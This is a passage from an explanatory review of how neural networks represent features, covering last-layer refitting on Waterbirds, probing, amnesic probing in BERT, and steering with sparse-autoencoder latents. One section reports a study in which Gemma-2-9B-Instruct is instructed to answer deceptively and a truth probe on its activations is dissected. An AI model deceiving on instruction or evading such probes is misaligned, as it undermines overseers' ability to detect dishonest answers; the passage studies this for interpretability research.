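The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually helps. Group DRO, a method that takes much more computation, trains the whole network to minimise the loss on its worst group. Its worst-group accuracy ranged from 1.5 points lower than refitting's to 3 points higher. It also requires group labels for every training example, while refitting requires them only for the held-out set.

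To see what the networks knew about birds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained them on versions of Waterbirds with different backgrounds and tested them on birds cut out and placed on plain grey:

| Backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Match the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always match the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
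| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a mismatched background recognised birds on grey almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds. The grey-trained network in the last row could not have learned the shortcut from its training images, yet it did about as badly on the ordinary test images as the network trained on the 95% version. Some of the errors on Waterbirds may therefore come from distracting or unfamiliar backgrounds rather than from the correlation itself.

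The networks in this experiment did use the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the output for a whole image is close to the sum of the outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. If the bird contributes 2 towards the correct class and the background contributes 3 towards the class it suggests, the output is 5 when they agree, 2 on a grey background and −1 when they disagree. The network represents the core feature, but the background outweighs it. If different units carry the two contributions, a new last layer can easily shrink the background's contribution and keep the bird's.

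### What robust training changes, and what pretraining had already supplied

Refitting the last layer also lets researchers compare training methods by the quality of their representations alone. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training, group DRO and two reweighting methods this way. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all six data sets, no robust method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 points after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite photographs where the test images came from later years. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from how its last layer weighted the features.

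The same seems true of weight decay and early stopping. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. Stopping early often helped the original classifier but made little difference to the refitted one.

On Waterbirds, however, the networks already had most of the information about birds before training began. They start from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 with those weights and fitted only a last layer to the balanced images, without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network that had also trained on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on more photographs, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%.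 Networks that started from random weights did poorly.

Success on Waterbirds therefore shows mainly that training on biased data preserved a useful feature, and gives little evidence about whether it can create one. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using the data set as a main measure of feature learning. CelebA is a somewhat better test because training on it improved every network they tried, although the best network without that training still reached 88.3%.

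### When refitting fails

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20s from scratch on the joined images of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a zero or a one, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise. When the digit always matched the label, every network relied on it completely and got 0% on the worst group. If the bottom half showed clothing or a digit from another pair, a linear classifier could still identify it from the last layer with high accuracy. The classifier was much less accurate if the bottom half showed a car or a truck. But when the top digit was wrong on 1% of the training images, the classifier identified the car or truck almost as well as it did from a network trained without informative digits.

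Exceptions help less if the core feature is unreliable too. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a linear network with two layers. In the simplest case, the input contains a core signal $c$ and a shortcut $s$. The label is $y=c+\varepsilon_c$, where $\varepsilon_c$ is random noise. In training, $s=y+\varepsilon_s$, but in deployment $s$ is only the noise $\varepsilon_s$. If the noises have variances $\eta_c^2$ and $\eta_s^2$, the best predictor in training is

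$$\alpha c+(1-\alpha)s,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta_s^2}{\eta_c^2+\eta_s^2}.$$

The network thus learns a mixture that favours the less noisy feature. If it has only one hidden unit, refitting the last layer can only multiply the whole mixture by a constant. Multiplying by $1/\alpha$ restores the core signal to full strength, but it also amplifies the shortcut's noise. The expected squared error in deployment is then

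$$\eta_c^2\Big(1+\frac{\eta_c^2}{\eta_s^2}\Big),$$

where $\eta_c^2$ is the smallest error that any predictor could achieve. A smaller multiplier does better when the shortcut dominates. With a core signal of variance 1 and the best multiplier, the errors are:

| Variance of core noise | Variance of shortcut noise | Share of the core signal in the mixture | Error after refitting, relative to the best possible |
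|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9% | 6.0 |

With more hidden units, refitting can also recombine different mixtures. Ye and colleagues prove that the factor $1+\eta_c^2/\eta_s^2$ is still an upper limit after long training if the core noise is smaller than the shortcut noise. If the core noise is much larger, the error can stay far above the best possible.

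Waterbirds normally meets the favourable condition, because the bird always determines the label and the background is wrong on 5% of the training images. Ye and colleagues made the bird less reliable by changing some labels, while keeping the background's error rate at 5%. They then compared refitting on a trained network with refitting on the pretrained network it started from. With correct labels, training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy by 1.81 points. With 10% of the labels wrong, training lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points, and it was already harmful at 6%. The test labels were correct throughout, so the loss came from what the networks had learned, not from scoring errors.

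The proposed remedy keeps some pretrained features frozen while the rest of the network trains. With 10% of labels wrong, it raised worst-group accuracy from 87.6% to 92.4%. Using only frozen pretrained features gave 93.1%, so at that noise level the remedy seems to work by preserving the pretrained features.

Refitting also sometimes recovers only part of the influence a feature could have. ImageNet networks mostly follow texture when an image's shape and texture conflict, as when a cat's shape is combined with an elephant's texture. A ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of such conflicts. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by refitting its last layer on images with the original textures removed. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

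### Which features stay decodable, and how strongly

The outcome also depends on what training does to features the network does not need. In their generated images of coloured, textured shapes, Hermann and Lampinen made two properties each predict the label perfectly. After training, decoders recovered colour much better than shape when those two were redundant, and shape better than texture when those two were. The order was the same in an untrained network. Training sometimes made the neglected property harder to decode, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

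They also trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, each with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs contained an easy feature, which a linear function can compute, and the other half contained an XOR feature. The XOR feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's reliability varied. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Decoders could recover the easy feature whether or not it predicted the label, but they could recover the XOR feature only when the network used it. Nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones.

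The individual inputs to the XOR feature were still partly decodable, with about 80% accuracy, but the network had not computed their XOR. Refitting the last layer would fail here because a new last layer cannot add the missing nonlinear computation. Refitting works on Waterbirds because pretraining had already taught the network to recognise birds.

Even a feature that a network has learned perfectly may take up little of its representation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two features through separate outputs: an easy one, the value of a single input, and a hard one, the parity of four other inputs. The networks got both right on all new examples, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. The activations formed two clusters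 when projected onto their two main directions of variation, and these clusters differed only in the easy feature.

A feature can account for most of the variance in a network's hidden activations without being used more than other features. Suppose a network has two hidden units with activations $3x_{\text{easy}}$ and $x_{\text{hard}}$, where both features are $\pm1$. The easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance. But if one output divides the first activation by 3 and another copies the second, both outputs depend on their features to the same degree. Reversing the hard answer takes a shift of just over 1 in its activation, compared with just over 3 for the easy answer. When Lampinen and colleagues edited their trained networks, they also found that much smaller edits were enough to reverse the hard answers.

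Learning order explains part of the imbalance, which shrank when the networks learned the hard feature first and vanished when Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variance from all combinations of the hard feature's inputs. Features present in 10% of examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. The preference for easy features appeared in many but not all architectures. ResNets trained to report colour, shape and texture represented shape most strongly, although colour was easiest to learn. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature.

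### From probes to removal in a language model

Linear probes have the same weakness on language models as on image networks. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can contain linguistic properties that the model's task doesn't require.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, relies on such properties by deleting them. They fitted a linear classifier to predict, for example, a word's part of speech from its final representation. They then projected the representation so that this classifier no longer worked, fitted another to what was left, and repeated the process until no linear classifier could do better than guessing the most common answer. Finally, they fed the altered representation into BERT's word-prediction layer.

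Deleting directions can do damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equally many random directions. Before any deletion, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly. (In this version of the test, the words were visible in the input.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the commonest answer | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted |
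|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect phrase starts well, but deleting that information did not harm the model's performance. Deleting coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, far more than random deletion did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and random deletion did nearly as much harm.

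A large drop in accuracy could also come from deleting information that merely correlates with the property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels for the deleted property and retraining the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the coarse part of speech, to 97.3%, but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting those had removed other information as well.

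When deletion has no effect, the conclusion applies only to the layer where the deletion was made. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end. The result also depends on the task. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.5%. The procedure also removes only what a linear classifier can find, so nonlinear layers after the deletion might still recover the property.

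### Taking a truth probe apart

Even when a probe's direction affects a model's answers, the parts that dominate the probe may not be the parts that affect the answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe that uses the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, to detect whether a statement is true. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and then judged factual statements as true or false.

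Tiwari and colleagues decomposed the activations with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate model that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of many learned directions, few of which are active at once. The strength of each direction is called a latent, and this autoencoder had 16,384 of them. They ranked the latents by how closely each direction aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each latent would affect the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200.

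Deleting 16 latents that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 reversed 27%. Deleting latents that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6%, and deleting random ones reversed about 1%. Deleting the probe-only latents changed the probe's output far more than deleting the shared ones did. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the reversals did not come from broken output.

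The evidence is weaker in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and deleted them on the other half. Deleting shared latents then reversed 12.2% of answers, and deleting probe-only latents reversed 8.5%. The model does depend on the probe's direction as a whole, since deleting all of it reversed 18.1% of answers. Deleting only 16 latents reversed 17.6% when the selection method considered how active each latent usually is as well as its probe weight. The mistake is therefore to infer a latent's causal importance from the probe's weights alone.

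These interventions also do not identify a mechanism for deception. Deleting the latents made the model more likely to answer "False", whether or not that was correct. Of the 90 answers that flipped in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The results come mainly from one layer of one model on one task.

### Steering compared with naturally occurring values

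Another common test, called steering, adds a direction to the activations instead of deleting it. Steering shows whether a feature *can* control a behaviour, but a large enough addition may trigger computations that never depend on the feature in ordinary use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with a latent in Gemma 2 2B that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names. It is more active when the input names a film or person the model has no information about. The model declined to answer 33% of 400 questions about such names, and 79% when Che and Li added a large multiple of the latent's direction.

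Che and Li then set the latent at the last token of the name to about the 95th percentile of its values on ordinary inputs. This raised the rate by only 1.5 points, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Setting it to the much higher value reached by steering raised the rate by 12 points. Some of steering's effect therefore comes from setting the latent to an unnaturally high value. Much of the rest probably comes from editing more tokens, since the original method changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt.

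A second test used a latent linked to familiar names. Across 500 pairs of names, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as the game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying all the activations at the name's last token from the common-name prompt to the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The activations at that token therefore contained the information that helped the model, but this latent did not.

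To measure such effects on one scale, Che and Li pair inputs that naturally lead to different behaviour and exchange the feature's value between them. *Installation* copies the value from an input that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't. *Removal* does the reverse. Each score is the resulting change in behaviour as a fraction of the natural difference. If a model declines 50% of questions about unknown names and 10% about known ones, and installation raises the rate for known names to 30%, the installation score is 0.5. In a third test, *rescue*, they disrupt an earlier layer, restore the feature's natural value in a later one, and measure how much of the disruption this reverses.

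| Model and candidate feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 147 latents for singular or plural subjects | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direction for unknown names | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B, direction for unknown names | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B, latent for unknown names | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 2B, latent for known names | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |

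The grammatical latents in the first row almost fully account for whether the small model preferred "is" or "are". For the two Gemma latents, all four effects are compatible with zero, but these tests used only 148 pairs, so they do not rule out a modest effect.

Llama and Gemma show opposite patterns for directions with the same meaning. A model with two signals, A and B, for an unfamiliar name can produce either pattern, depending on how it combines them:

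| The model declines when | Installing A where neither signal is present | Removing A where both are present |
|---|---|---|
| either signal is present | full effect | no effect |
| both signals are present | no effect | full effect |

The output depends on A in both rows, but each intervention detects this for only one of the rules. Llama's results resemble the first row and Gemma's the second. Che and Li don't show that the models contain such rules, and Llama's removal score could also be low because later layers compensate for the edit. Either way, a removal score near zero at one token can't show that a model doesn't use a feature.

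There is more than one way to edit activations so that the latents take natural values. For the grammatical latents, a second method matched the requested values more exactly, but its installation score was only 0.80 and its rescue score 0.56. The two methods changed other parts of the activations differently, and later layers respond to the activations as a whole. Even if each latent has a natural value, the edited activations may still be ones that no real input would produce.

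### Signals that a network has suppressed

An output can also stop responding to a feature that the network still represents. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a small artificial network, where they could trace each feature exactly. The network compresses 16 inputs into four numbers and reconstructs each input with a ReLU output. The compression represents two of the inputs, A and B, in opposite directions. Samanta and colleagues held the compression fixed and trained the network to keep its output for B near zero.

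The output for B has the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+b)$. In 100 such networks, the score $s$ still rose when B was present, but training had made the bias $b$ so negative that the output stayed at zero. Detection accuracy is the chance that an input with B gets a higher output than one without it, counting ties as half. It was 0.505 after suppression, about the same as guessing. Restoring only $b$ to its old value raised it to 0.815.

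When Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, the output for B rose sharply, but detection fell to 0.159 because the output was usually larger for inputs without B. An increase in output alone is therefore not enough to show recovery. For the same reason, tests of steering need control inputs where the behaviour should not appear.

The outcome changed when Samanta and colleagues let the compression adapt too. They took 30 of the suppressed networks and trained them on only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution to the compressed representation shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025, although the loss did not include B's output. When they set B to zero in the inputs during this training, its contribution stayed at 0.2. B is independent of the other inputs, so it adds noise to the representation they share, and shrinking its contribution reduces errors on the other outputs.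 A similar effect might help explain why Hermann and Lampinen found irrelevant features less decodable after training, but these networks are far simpler than theirs.

After B had shrunk, a linear probe's score for detecting it fell from 0.867 to 0.508. A more flexible probe made of decision trees still scored 0.718, so a linear probe can fail even when a feature remains. Adding noise one-tenth the size of a typical pre-suppression activation lowered the tree probe's score to 0.506, because what remained of B was small enough for slight noise to hide.
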